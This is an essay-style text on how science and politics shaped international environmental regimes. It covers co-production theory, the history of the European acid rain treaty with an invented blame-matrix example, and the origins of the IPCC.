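The following year, White House officials demanded changes to the climate section of a report by the Environmental Protection Agency. According to an internal memo that Demeritt quotes, the new caveats would have created uncertainty "where there is essentially none". Rather than print them, the agency's scientists deleted almost everything about climate change from the report.

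## The view that science and regimes shape each other

Haas and Boehmer-Christiansen disagree about whether science shapes politics or politics shapes science, but both treat the two as separate. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, rejects that separation. Her *States of Knowledge* (2004) defines co-production as the proposition that people's ways of knowing the world are inseparable from the ways they choose to live in it. In her view, scientific knowledge is neither a simple mirror of nature nor a by-product of political interests.

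This view claims more than that scientists and governments influence each other, which hardly anyone in the debate denies. Haas accepts that funders influence what scientists study, and Skolnikoff accepts that scientists put climate change on the agenda. If mutual influence were all the view claimed, a historian could still assign each side a share of the credit.

Before scientists can agree on an answer, somebody has to settle what the problem is, whose training qualifies them to speak about it, and which measurements count. In their account of co-production, Jasanoff and her colleagues argue that people settle these things while deciding who will govern and how.

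Suppose that in the polluted lake case each country has so far looked after its own shore. The northern ministry counts dead fish and relies on a fisheries officer, while the southern ministry tests drinking water and relies on a public health doctor. They then set up a joint commission, which needs a figure both will accept and chooses the lake's average concentration of phosphorus, a nutrient in fertiliser. Measuring it takes sampling stations on both shores, which only a joint body can run, and makes lake chemists the relevant experts. Soon everyone is discussing the lake's phosphorus budget. The commission exists to manage this budget, and nobody could have calculated it without the commission, so it makes little sense to ask which produced the other. But the phosphorus is there whether or not a commission measures it, and the chemists can still get the amount wrong.

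### From local weather to a global climate

In his chapter on climate in Jasanoff's collection, the science policy scholar Clark Miller applies the idea to a change in the meaning of "climate". For most of the twentieth century, climatologists treated climate as the average of local weather. The US Department of Agriculture's 1941 yearbook, *Climate and Man*, gave more than 1,100 of its 1,200 pages to regional patterns of climate and farming and to figures for individual states.

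In 1966 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that even the more extreme estimates of warming from rising carbon dioxide were generally below five or ten degrees. It noted that earlier natural changes in climate had sometimes been catastrophic locally but had not stopped "the steady advance of civilization", and it saw no global risk. When Clark Miller was writing, the IPCC's estimate for a doubling of carbon dioxide was 1.5 to 4.5 degrees, so the expected warming had not grown. The difference was that scientists, using computer models of the atmosphere's circulation, had come to represent the climate as a single system of air, oceans, ice and vegetation, which could be at risk as a whole.

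The Academy still resisted treating climate change as a single global problem in 1983. It wrote that the problem "appears intractable" when viewed as global pollution, but that when viewed as many local changes in rainfall, rivers and sea level, it is one more stress to which countries adapt. In 1988 governments created the IPCC, which built its reports around the global system.

Clark Miller argues that the idea of a global climate gave governments a reason to build global institutions, which in turn gave the idea authority it had lacked. He therefore describes the IPCC as both an agent and a product of co-production. When only a handful of American and European scientists promoted the idea, people elsewhere had reason to distrust it. Some still distrusted it after the IPCC was founded in 1988, because the models came from a few rich countries and simulated the Indian monsoon poorly.

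His evidence shows that the definition of the problem and the institutions changed within a few years of each other, but it shows less clearly that each change depended on the other. By his own account, the global view was already gaining support in the early 1980s, before the IPCC existed, so a follower of Haas could argue that the scientists simply learned something and then persuaded governments.

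### How climate politics became geophysical

In *Producing the Climate* (2016), the political scientist Bentley Allan asks why governments came to treat the climate as geophysical (a matter of gases, heat and moving air) rather than bioecological (a matter of living systems such as forests and soils).

Allan's explanation begins in the 1950s, when US government agencies, especially parts of the military, steered and accelerated the growth of the geophysical sciences. The armed forces had practical reasons to fund research on the oceans and the atmosphere, since their submarines and aircraft travelled through them. He argues that these sciences set the frame in which climate politics still takes place.

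During the emissions negotiations of the 1990s, states asked for studies of carbon sinks, which are forests, soils and other stores that take carbon dioxide out of the air. They had a stake in the findings because a country with growing forests might be able to count the uptake against its emissions. Scientists and experts in international organisations responded by widening the definition of the climate problem to include more greenhouse gases and the ways people use land, which brought decisions such as ploughing up pasture into the scope of climate negotiations.

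States therefore decided which sciences grew and, later, which new question the experts had to take up, but not what the answers were. In a summary of the study published by CIPS (2015), a policy research centre in Ottawa, Allan argued that state power influenced scientists but that they kept the authority to define the climate and calculate its details. A government could ask for forests to count, but it still needed specialists to work out how much carbon a growing forest absorbs.

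The military funding fits neither of the other two views well. An American admiral paying for ocean research in 1955 cannot have been preparing a consensus for a climate treaty, because nobody was negotiating one. He influenced climate politics without intending to. But the scientists who later warned governments were not independent of them either, since their methods came partly from an earlier government decision. Of the four meanings of "manufacturing consensus", this is closest to choosing the questions, except that no sponsor had the eventual result in mind.

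This view has two weak points. Arrhenius had already made a geophysical calculation of global warming in 1896, so the military did not invent that frame. At most, its money made the frame dominant, and confirming this would require knowing what ecologists would have done with the same budget. The dates also seem to conflict. Allan places the decisive events in the 1950s, while Clark Miller finds that official American reports treated climate change as a local matter into the 1980s. Both can be right if military money paid for the tools and the global interpretation came later, but a view that fits both dates is hard to disprove.

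If the money had gone to ecology, governments might have started by bargaining over forests and farmland and only later turned to power stations, but carbon dioxide would have trapped the same amount of heat.

### Boundary organisations

Jasanoff and her colleagues explain why science and politics look so separate even if people settle scientific and political questions together. They attribute the separation to boundary work, the effort of drawing and defending a line between what is scientific and what is political. A boundary organisation manages that line and answers to both scientists and governments. De Donà (2022), in *Is it only about science and policy?*, credits the concept of a boundary organisation to the political scientist David Guston and places it among proposals for better dialogue between scientists and governments.

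The concept gives historians something more specific to study than "society" or "knowledge". An organisation has rules about who nominates authors, who reviews drafts and who approves the final text, and historians can find out who wrote those rules and when they changed. The concept also suggests why a body that governments created might still report things they dislike. If scientists stop trusting the body, its reports lose their value to the governments that wanted something persuasive.

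Diplomacy can create a line between science and politics. The IPCC became a more purely scientific body partly because diplomats moved the bargaining over a climate treaty elsewhere. In 1990 the head of the UN Environment Programme wanted the IPCC to negotiate the climate convention. Developing countries objected that poverty, fairness and access to technology were political matters, and won a separate negotiating committee under the UN General Assembly. According to Clark Miller, their criticism of the IPCC then eased because it seemed less able to make political decisions. In late 1991 scientists persuaded the IPCC to extend its peer review rules from the group working on climate science to the groups working on impacts and responses.

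The line between science and politics later helped a government that wanted to stay out of the regime. In 2001 the administration of George W. Bush dismissed the IPCC's conclusions as "UN science". After the IPCC pointed out that well over half its authors and reviewers were American, the administration formally accepted the conclusions. It still rejected the Kyoto Protocol, arguing that whether to join was a political question.

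De Donà notes that some scholars of international relations have resisted the concept. His study of UN talks on soil and desertification gives one reason for caution, which is that governments differ in what they accept as knowledge. Some delegates appeal to science and others to traditional knowledge. A body that stands between science and policy at the UN may therefore face several versions of each.

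### Whether findings have force of their own

The Swedish sociologists Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist brought co-production into the study of treaties. Their paper *The Role of Science in Environmental Regimes* (2002) used the European acid rain treaty to argue that knowledge never moves freely and that its value results from negotiation. On this argument, science has no political force until institutions give it some. Even a true finding reaches a ministry only if somebody puts it into a form the ministry can use and the ministry has some reason to treat it as relevant.

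Haas (2018), in *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics*, takes nearly the opposite view. He presents science as a source of authority opposed to rule by force, religion or wealth, and says that people grant scientists authority because they expect to benefit from them. But he also reports that there have been 140 global environmental assessments since 1977. That gives Lidskog and Sundqvist some support, since governments seldom seem content to rely on published research alone.

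Climate change gives this view some support. Jasanoff (2011), in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, points out that if scientific agreement led to political agreement, climate should have been an easy case. Scientists agreed strongly, and the IPCC had organised one of the most open reviews ever, yet the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed. She argues that the credibility of science depends at least as much on the people and institutions that speak for it as on how far scientists agree. However, a government can accept the science and still refuse to pay for the remedy, as the Bush administration did, at least formally. Copenhagen shows that consensus is not enough, but it does not show that the conference failed because the science lacked credibility.

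Lidskog and Sundqvist (2015), in *When Does Science Matter?*, also respond to Haas's advice that science should stay away from policy until scientists agree. They argue that this advice concentrates on the formal design of the relationship between science and policy and neglects its context and informal side. They add, as De Donà reports, that an arrangement that works in one culture may fail in another, so no single distance between scientists and officials is right everywhere. Their earlier argument also suggests that, if institutions give findings their force, experts who reach agreement in isolation may find that nobody is obliged to listen.

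The usual explanation of Europe's success with air pollution also counts against isolating scientists from policy makers. Grennfelt, Lidskog and colleagues write in *Towards Robust European Air Pollution Policies* that people generally credit close relations between the two groups, and that efforts on climate and marine pollution have met larger obstacles. This is suggestive at best, because the workshop report's evidence is received opinion. The IPCC's history partly supports Haas, because developing countries trusted the panel more once it was visibly separate from the negotiations, though governments had to arrange that separation.

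### If everything shapes everything

A theory that allows influence in every direction may be compatible with any history. Jasanoff raises this worry herself, quoting a children's song: "Everything hangs together because it's all one piece". She presents co-production as an "idiom", a way of interpreting events, and not as a theory with laws and predictions. In her view it calls for illustration rather than proof, and she concedes that prediction is the hardest case for it. But illustrations can't show how often the pattern fails.

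Johan Söderberg (2026) objects in *Vägval i miljösociologin* that if science and politics are a single hybrid, scientists can no longer act as a check on people in power. He thinks Lidskog, Sundqvist and others worried so much about rule by experts that they neglected organised climate denial. He quotes Brian Wynne, a leading figure in the field, who conceded in 1996 that sociological observations of this kind could contribute to "a political demolition" of the case for controlling greenhouse gases.

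An idea can be correct even if people use it in unwelcome ways. But Söderberg also identifies a real division among scholars. Some hold that an expert is whoever others recognise as one, which makes it hard to say what separates a climate scientist from a lobbyist with a doctorate. Co-production doesn't require this definition. The lake commission may have decided that chemists were the relevant experts, but the accuracy of their measurements didn't depend on its decision.

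Co-production can be tested against a particular case. It predicts that the definition of the problem, the choice of experts and the measure will change along with the institutions, and that scientists and officials will both end up with a position that neither held at the start. It is wrong about the lake if researchers were already calculating a phosphorus budget for the whole lake ten years before the commission, and the commission simply adopted it. Haas's account would then fit better. Co-production is also wrong if the ministries' early papers already named the measure and the experts, and the scientists only filled in the numbers, which would favour the view that governments lead.

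By this standard, the 1990s half of Allan's study is weaker than the 1950s half. States asked for sinks to be included and the experts included them, which looks much like governments leading. Charis Thompson's chapter in Jasanoff's collection may be a better fit. Under the international treaty on trade in endangered species, African elephants went from "endangered" to "manageable". Thompson argues that this happened as African states developed a shared position that allowed for regional differences, and not because of any new finding about elephant biology. Her account would be in doubt if population surveys turned out to have changed first.

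Co-production is often compatible with the other two views. It is most useful for explaining what a regime covers and least useful for explaining whether or when a treaty forms. Once people have agreed on a definition of the problem, experts may lead governments or follow them.

Haas and Jasanoff disagree about why countries respond differently to the same evidence. Haas expects different responses if experts hold official posts in one country but not the other. Jasanoff expects them even where experts have equal access, because the United States, Britain and Germany each have their own accepted ways of testing public claims, which she calls civic epistemologies. Comparing two countries with similar numbers of experts in office but different traditions of public argument would help distinguish these explanations.

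Moving knowledge between institutions provides a similar test of co-production. *European air pollution assessments* examines whether the scientific framework built under the acid rain convention could keep its credibility and legitimacy when the European Union began making its own air pollution laws. If credibility depends partly on the arrangement that produced the knowledge, some of it should be lost in the move. Many of the same governments took part in both institutions, which made this an easy case. A smooth transfer would therefore be only weak evidence against co-production, while a rough one would be good evidence for it.

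## Which came first in the European acid rain treaty

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into acid in the air and can fall with the rain hundreds of miles away. The soils of southern Norway and Sweden do little to neutralise the acid, and many lakes and rivers there lost their fish. People often cite LRTAP, the treaty that followed in 1979, as a case of governments listening to scientists.

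Much of the evidence comes from people who took part. *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) collects the memories of Soviet, West German, Canadian, Swedish and Dutch officials who worked on the treaty. These officials wrote 25 years after the signing and were proud of the result, but several gave reasons for the treaty that had little to do with science.

### From a newspaper article to an expert group

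In October 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén published an article in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* about an "insidious chemical warfare" among the nations of Europe. He argued that Scandinavian rain and lakes had become much more acidic over the previous decade and blamed Europe's growing sulphur dioxide emissions.

Others saw the problem before Odén. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the English chemist Robert Angus Smith used the term "acid rain" in 1872. Between 1955 and 1963, Eville Gorham worked out much of the cause and the damage in England and Canada, but met what he called a "thundering silence". In 1967, by contrast, a newspaper and a government took an interest, which fits Lidskog and Sundqvist's claim that findings have little political force until institutions give them some.

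Odén's data came largely from a network that Swedish scientists had started in 1947 to learn how much the rain fertilised crops, not to support a treaty. But he did not have a scientific consensus behind him. According to *A chronology of global air quality*, much of the Swedish reaction was critical, and scientists still understood little about how the compounds behaved in the air.

The Swedish government acted within weeks anyway. Its minister of industry raised the issue at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly Western industrial states, which ignored it. The Swedish official Göran Persson then tried the OECD's air pollution committee, where most members thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. When he felt he was losing, he reminded them that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had crossed continents.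 This analogy with something they already accepted persuaded the committee that acid rain might be worth investigating.

Scientists from Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland formed an expert group in April 1970 to plan the investigation. Hov and Grennfelt (2025), in *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy*, show how closely science and government overlapped in the group. Persson had proposed that the Nordic countries take the lead, and chaired the air pollution committee of Nordforsk, the Nordic research body that hosted the group. He had studied under the chemist Cyrill Brosset, who led the expert group's work on ground measurements. The coordinator, Brynjulf Ottar, ran the new Norwegian Institute for Air Research (NILU) and had earlier studied the spread of war gases for Norway's defence research institute. The group looks a lot like one of Haas's epistemic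 communities, since a few people in it shared training, a causal belief and a policy aim, and some of them held official posts.

In 1972 the Swedish government presented a case study to the UN environment conference in Stockholm. It had chosen the meteorologist Bert Bolin to lead the work, and Odén was one of the authors. They estimated how much of Sweden's sulphur came from abroad and warned that, on current trends, half of the country's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within 50 years. Other governments had some reason to want a second opinion, because Sweden wanted the problem on the agenda and Odén, who had raised the alarm, had helped to assess it.

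### Two independent checks

Eleven West European countries, most of them not Nordic, took part in the OECD project on sulphur pollution. Researchers compiled emissions data, sampled air and rain, and modelled how sulphur travelled. They concluded in 1977 that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in every European country. Few people now doubted that the pollution crossed borders, though some still doubted the amounts.

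Whether acid rain killed fish was a separate and more bitter question. Norway had funded a research programme on acid rain since 1972, and the environment ministry paid on condition that the programme looked at fish. NILU's own history records a "unanimous conclusion" at the programme's 1976 conference that acid rain was behind the deaths. The physiologist Lars Walløe remembered the period differently at a 2017 symposium, which Grennfelt (2018) summarises in *Acid Rain*. He recalled that professors at the University of Oslo attacked the early results, and that foreign governments' representatives intensified the criticism at the 1976 conference. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then environment minister, asked Walløe to take over the steering committee and reorganise the programme.

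Its final report in 1980 attributed the loss of salmon and trout to acid rain, but found no effect on the growth of Norwegian forests. The forest result did not help a government trying to show how much harm its neighbours were doing.

British scientists and politicians rejected the finding about fish. A senior member of the Royal Society said that British scientists had to confirm every important foreign result. Between 1984 and 1990 a joint British, Swedish and Norwegian programme checked the finding, with money from Britain's electricity and coal industries, and the main conclusions did not change. This is good evidence that sponsorship did not produce the finding, because the sponsors on the two sides wanted opposite answers. But states had signed LRTAP a decade before these results, when most experts accepted that sulphur travelled long distances and many still disputed its effects where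 it landed.

### The blame matrix

The modellers' most influential product was a table that officials came to call the blame matrix. It lists how much of the sulphur landing on each country came from each other country. Modellers calculate these amounts from each country's emissions, weather records and estimates of how quickly sulphur falls out of the air.

Here is an invented example, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur a year. The wind blows mostly from Westland across Midland to Northland.

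| Falls on | From Westland | From Midland | From Northland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westland | 400 | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| Midland | 200 | 250 | 10 | 460 |
| Northland | 150 | 150 | 40 | 340 |
| The sea | 250 | 150 | 50 | 450 |
| Total emitted | 1,000 | 600 | 100 | 1,700 |

Midland emits 600 and receives 460, of which only 250 is its own. If it cut emissions by 30 per cent alone, the amount falling on it would drop by 75. It would drop by the other 63 only if its neighbours cut too. Suppose Midland's minister has never seen this table and believes that sulphur lands near the chimney it came from. The totals of 600 and 460 seem to fit that belief. She expects a 30 per cent cut at home to reduce what falls on Midland by 30 per cent, or 138, and sees nothing to gain from a treaty.

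Northland would gain far more than Westland from a treaty. Cutting alone removes 12 of Northland's 340, while a joint cut removes 102. Westland gets a reduction of 120 by acting alone and 135 with a treaty, so it has little reason to sign. Its neighbours can also find a figure in the table to complain about.

Real tables show a similar pattern. In the figures for 2000 that Sliggers and Kakebeeke reprint, 5 per cent of the sulphur that fell on Norway came from its own emissions and 18 per cent came from Britain. Britain produced 68 per cent of the sulphur that fell on it, and Norway's contribution there rounded to zero. Germany was in a position like Midland's, with 47 per cent coming from its own emissions.

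But a blame matrix counts only sulphur, not the damage it does. If Midland's minister thinks the sulphur does no harm, the extra 63 is worth nothing to her. West Germany had the OECD results from 1977 but still opposed a treaty in 1978.

### Whose idea was the monitoring network?

The OECD project had covered only Western Europe. In 1977 the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which had members on both sides of the Iron Curtain, started a wider monitoring and modelling programme called EMEP. Governments created the programme, and EMEP describes its main task as giving them scientific information for negotiating and evaluating limits on emissions.

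Historians disagree about where the idea came from. Some credit the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who wanted détente, the easing of Cold War tensions, to continue after the 1975 Helsinki conference on European security. The historian Rothschild (2016) credits a Norwegian proposal. According to New York University's summary of her account, *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016), the impetus came from Norwegian scientists and environmental officials working on acid rain. Norway then used its contacts from the network to win Eastern support for a treaty, and used that support to get Western polluters to negotiate.

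The dates support Rothschild's account. Experts held a planning meeting in Oslo in December 1974, about a year before Moscow proposed European cooperation on the environment. Norway also pressed to include long-range air pollution in the Helsinki agreement. The Soviet account doesn't really contradict hers. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet vice-minister for the environment, recalls in Sliggers and Kakebeeke's collection that Western governments dismissed Moscow's proposal for a conference as propaganda. Soviet experts then searched the papers from earlier conferences for a problem that would better serve their diplomatic aim, and settled on acid rain.

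But Norway needed the Soviet Union to join. Jan Thompson, who took part in the talks in Moscow, told the 2017 symposium that no other Eastern country would have joined otherwise. Détente gave Norway a chance to carry out its plan.

### What secrecy did to the science

Rothschild argues that fears about national security and sharing data with the enemy influenced both the monitoring network and the models. The standard model needed each country's emissions for each square on a map. The Soviet Union refused to provide these figures because a map of its sulphur emissions would also have shown where its industry was. It was also reluctant to host monitoring stations.

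The compromise was two modelling centres, one in Oslo and one in Moscow. The Soviet government reported only its national total. The Moscow centre ran its own model, which Soviet scientists had tested on fallout from nuclear explosions, and planned to report, at least every six hours, how much sulphur crossed each 150-kilometre stretch of the western border. Oslo would do the same for pollution heading east. Moscow also did the calculations for Soviet allies until 1991. American export rules held up the purchase of even a single portable computer for the Moscow centre.

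Western modellers therefore could not fully check the Soviet figures. It also suited the Soviet government to report that several times more acid rain entered its European territory than left it for the west. Experts from both sides met in Oslo and decided that they could compare the two centres' results, which is some reassurance, but less than seeing the data would have given. Politics had limited how much detail anyone could see, which made errors harder to find. This was a real problem, though much less serious than altering a conclusion.

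Over time the experts gained some independence from the diplomats. They won an argument to write technical reports only in English rather than wait for official translations. Members of EMEP's steering group met the Soviet modellers over vodka in their Geneva hotel and settled problems that had stalled in the formal sessions. If Cross is right that experts who know each other well persuade governments more easily, governments had made the expert community more persuasive than it was at the start.

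### A treaty without limits

When Norway proposed a convention in 1978, the Nordic and socialist countries supported it, and Britain, France and West Germany opposed it. The British delegates doubted that acid rain crossed borders at all. Norway and Sweden replied that several times more sulphur fell on them than they emitted. EMEP's first results came at the end of the year and, in Sokolovsky's words, "put the United Kingdom's delegation in a corner". The West Germans and the French then argued instead that few countries cared about the problem.

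The measurements had an effect, because opponents stopped disputing the facts and began disputing the problem's priority. But they did not produce a strong treaty. The parties promised to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and to reduce it "as far as possible", but set no figures. Western governments didn't believe the East would keep a numerical promise, and some kept out any article on future protocols. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish diplomat, thinks most governments accepted air pollution as a subject for negotiation because they needed a harmless channel between East and West while talks on arms control and human rights were stuck.

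Sokolovsky recalls that the Green party in the West German parliament weakened the government's position during these talks by pointing to dying forests. If accurate, this would give science a larger part. But Dieter Jost, a West German delegate, dates the forest alarm to 1982 and notes that the Greens had no federal party at the time of the talks. Sokolovsky seems to have placed later events a few years too early.

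### Thirty per cent

The first protocol, in September 1984, contained no limits on pollution either. It committed governments to paying for EMEP's coordinating centres on a fixed scale, replacing voluntary contributions from the Nordic countries, the Soviet Union and the UN. This made the science less dependent on the states that most wanted a treaty. By 2004 Germany was paying 23 per cent of the required contributions, Britain 13 per cent and Norway 1.5 per cent.

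By then governments were already bargaining over cuts. In June 1983 Norway, Sweden and Finland had proposed that every party reduce its sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. The United States and Britain objected that the science did not justify that number, and Björkbom, whose own country had proposed it, says they were right. Canada, which wanted the United States to cut the pollution drifting over the border, gathered nine West European governments in Ottawa in March 1984 to form the "30% Club".

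Jost describes how officials at a conference in Munich that June convinced themselves, in one afternoon and evening, that a cut of about 30 per cent was feasible. Filters on power station chimneys could remove 80 to 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, and fitting them to all the large plants would cut most countries' total emissions by about 30 per cent. The figure came from what engineers could do, and nobody had worked out whether it would save the lakes.

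The Soviet Union also backed the cut. Björkbom suspects that Moscow saw a chance to divide NATO, because the West Germans who opposed new American missiles on their soil also tended to care about the environment. Sokolovsky says that Soviet plans to switch from coal and oil to gas would have reduced emissions by at least 43 per cent anyway. Both explanations may be true, and neither involves new findings about lakes. To protect its industrial secrets, the Soviet Union insisted on the option of cutting the sulphur that crossed its borders instead of its total emissions, and the protocol's title includes that option.

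Twenty-one states signed the sulphur protocol in Helsinki in July 1985, but Britain, the United States and Poland did not. The Czech scientist Bedřich Moldan told the 2017 symposium that Czechoslovakia signed when it was plainly unable to comply.

West Germany's change of position mattered most, and it came from concern about forests. In 1980 the soil scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was releasing aluminium in the soil and endangering trees across Europe. News magazines ran many pictures of dying forests, and the government reversed its position in 1982. Grennfelt and colleagues say the alarms were often exaggerated. Surveys found thinning treetops, but researchers had trouble showing that acid rain was the cause, or the only one. The Norwegian programme had already looked for forest damage and found none.

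Jost and Willem Kakebeeke, the Dutch negotiator, both think the press coverage did more than the scientific papers, although the journalists drew on years of research. In the terms of the blame matrix, Midland's minister had known for years how much sulphur came from abroad, but only now thought it was harming her country. So the first binding limits followed public alarm over damage that scientists had not agreed on. That doesn't make the limits a mistake, because the same sulphur was killing fish.

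Every party met the target, and together they cut emissions by more than half. But some states outside the protocol cut theirs by about as much. New gas and nuclear plants and, later, the collapse of Eastern European industry caused much of the reduction, so the protocol's effect is hard to isolate.

### Critical loads

Negotiators and industry both wanted a better basis for the next round than a flat percentage cut. The Swedish expert Jan Nilsson promoted the critical load, the amount of deposition that an ecosystem can bear without significant harm. Scientists were sceptical at first. The Nordic Council of Ministers supported a series of workshops that brought scientists and officials together, and opinion changed. In 1988 the treaty's governing body decided to base new negotiations on critical loads.

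Each country then mapped its own critical loads, using manuals that the Netherlands prepared. For lakes, researchers mostly used the water's capacity to neutralise acid, and for forests the ratio of aluminium to calcium in soil water. Modellers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis combined the maps with the blame matrix and the cost of filters, and looked for the cheapest emission cuts that would reach a given level of protection.

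In the invented example, suppose Northland's lakes can bear 200 and Westland's can bear 500. A flat 30 per cent cut removes 510 from total emissions but leaves Northland with 238, which is still too much. Westland has to cut 300, although its own lakes were never in danger.

But 40 per cent of Northland's emissions come down on Northland itself, compared with 25 per cent of Midland's and 15 per cent of Westland's. If every tonne costs the same to avoid, the cheapest solution is for Northland to stop emitting altogether and for Midland to cut 400. The total cut is 500, less than under the flat cut, and Northland's load falls to exactly 200. In practice the last tonnes cost the most to avoid, so the modellers had to include costs that rise as cuts get deeper.

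Westland would like this answer and Midland would hate it. Governments and industry therefore had good reasons to attack the models, and the institute let them check the data. Someone also has to decide how much harm counts as significant under the definition, which is partly a political choice. Tuinstra, Hordijk and Kroeze (2006) conclude in *Moving boundaries in transboundary air pollution* that the knowledge and its institutional setting can't be separated, which is the co-production view.

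Governments used the method for the second sulphur protocol, signed in 1994. It set national ceilings that drew on the maps and models, instead of one percentage for everyone. Britain supported this protocol after refusing the first. Björkbom attributes this largely to the government's defeat of the coal miners' union, which left it free to deregulate the energy industry. Scientists' calculations did much to determine how large the cuts would be, but a state's willingness to make them still depended on its energy politics.

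### What smaller states heard

Agreement also spread across Europe for a reason that had little to do with evidence. In *European Politics with a Scientific Face* (1998), the political scientist Stacy VanDeveer studied states on the edge of European politics, many of them formerly communist. They contributed less research on the effects of pollution than the large states and had other priorities. VanDeveer found that a major lesson, perhaps the main one, that their officials took from the treaty's scientific assessments was where the powerful states planned to take policy. When those states agreed on which studies they needed and what goals the studies should serve, officials elsewhere concluded that they should pay attention.

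A government could adopt the policy without examining the evidence itself. Counting the countries that endorse an assessment would therefore overestimate how many independently reached the same view. This is also a problem for Haas, because a policy that spreads after experts report may be spreading through the influence of large states. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to check whether officials in a small country cited the findings or neighbouring countries' policies.

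### Which direction fits which stage

Scientists began the stage that Levy, Young and Zürn call agenda formation before there was a scientific consensus. One government was sympathetic to Odén, but many people doubted him. Agreement that sulphur crosses borders came later, from measurements that governments paid for. In this case the official programmes helped produce consensus by producing evidence. British industry later paid for a test of the disputed part and got the same answer.

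Diplomacy explains the 1979 convention better than science does. Norway would probably have waited longer for a treaty if the Soviet Union had not been looking for a conference topic. If agreement that sulphur crosses borders had been enough, West Germany would have supported emission limits that year. Measurements of that sulphur still mattered, because without them Britain could have gone on denying that there was anything to negotiate.

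In 1985 governments chose a target that scientists had not recommended, partly because of damage that scientists had not explained. The 1994 protocol best fits the usual account, in which experts work out what is needed and governments act on it. But by then the treaty was 15 years old, and its own negotiators had asked for the calculations.

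## Who created the IPCC, and what it changed

On climate change, as on acid rain, governments set up an official expert body before signing a treaty. They created the IPCC in 1988 and signed the climate convention in 1992. But some of the officials who created the IPCC hoped it would delay a treaty that a group of scientists had already suggested.

### Villach, 1985

In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria. Three organisations had invited them: the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which links national weather services, and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation. The scientists worked from a long assessment directed by Bert Bolin, who had led Sweden's 1972 acid rain study, and funded mostly by UNEP. They concluded that the world could warm more in the first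 half of the twenty-first century than it ever had in human history.

In *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, Franz (1997) found little new in the figures from the Villach conference, where climate scientists are often said to have reached a consensus. The conference estimated that a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the earth by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, the same range that a 1979 report for the US National Academy of Sciences had given and that the IPCC would later use. Villach put more weight on other gases, such as methane, which together warm the earth almost as much as the added carbon dioxide. Counting them brought the equivalent of a doubling forward to as early as 2030. But an Academy report had already argued in 1983 that carbon dioxide should not be the only concern.

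Between 1980 and 1985 the advice changed much more than the science. A 1980 conference held by the same three organisations in the same town had concluded that it was too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide. In 1985 the scientists told governments that policies on energy and fossil fuels could greatly affect future warming, and asked the sponsors to consider a global convention if one proved necessary.

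Franz attributes the new advice partly to who attended and on what terms. The scientists came in a personal capacity, and the organisers asked them to leave national policy aside, so nobody had to defend the conclusions to a ministry at home. Some were engineers and biologists new to climate work who found the projections alarming. The sponsors also wanted policy advice. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian biologist who ran UNEP, urged the meeting to discuss the costs and benefits of a radical shift away from fossil fuels.

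Seven months earlier, governments had signed a convention to protect the ozone layer, which made another global treaty seem possible. The American scientist Thomas Malone had told Congress in 1984 that the uncertainties called for "caution not panic". At Villach he said he had changed his mind and that it was time to start work on a climate convention. He cited both the finding about the other gases and the progress on ozone.

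UN agencies therefore paid for most of the assessment, chose many of the participants and pressed them for recommendations, and the head of one agency wanted a treaty. The assessment's estimates were no higher than those of American committees that urged caution, which suggests that this pressure didn't distort the science. It more plausibly influenced the recommendations, which depend on how much risk people will accept as well as on evidence.

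### Six advisers and a letter

Tolba acted quickly on the recommendations. UNEP was already calling for a climate convention in a 1985 planning document. Tolba began consulting WMO and ICSU about one, and wrote to US Secretary of State George Shultz urging the United States to act.

In July 1986 the three sponsors appointed an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with each choosing two members. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, describes the group as badly designed. It didn't have to report to any government, or even to its sponsors' governing bodies, and one observer compared its members to private consultants. Bolin, a member, recalled that the group had "no money and no muscle". Another member eventually got a grant from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund to hold two workshops in the autumn of 1987, in Villach and in Bellagio, Italy. Participants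 proposed limiting warming to 0.1 degrees a decade. Some of them began planning a larger conference in Toronto, which in June 1988 called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005.

Meanwhile, Tolba's letter had started a separate process in Washington, which led to the IPCC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1985 | Scientists at Villach suggest considering a convention |
| 1986 | American agencies debate Tolba's letter and propose an intergovernmental assessment |
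| July 1986 | UNEP, WMO and ICSU appoint the advisory group |
| May 1987 | WMO's congress asks its Executive Council to arrange further work on greenhouse gases |
| June 1987 | The Executive Council asks for an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess climate change |
| September and November 1987 | Workshops at Villach and Bellagio propose limits on warming |
| March 1988 | WMO asks governments whether they want to join an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
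| June 1988 | The Toronto conference calls for emission cuts |
| November 1988 | The IPCC holds its first session |
| August 1990 | The IPCC approves its first report |
| December 1990 | The UN General Assembly sets up a committee to negotiate a convention |
| June 1992 | Governments sign the convention in Rio de Janeiro |

Michael Oppenheimer, who took part in the 1987 workshops and the Toronto conference, wrote in 1989 that the Bellagio report had provided a basis for Toronto, which had then given impetus to the IPCC. In that account, scientists agreed on limits and governments responded by creating a panel. Agrawala rejects it because the Executive Council voted three months before the first workshop and a year before Toronto. The hot American summer of 1988, another popular explanation, also came too late. These events may have increased interest in the panel once it existed.

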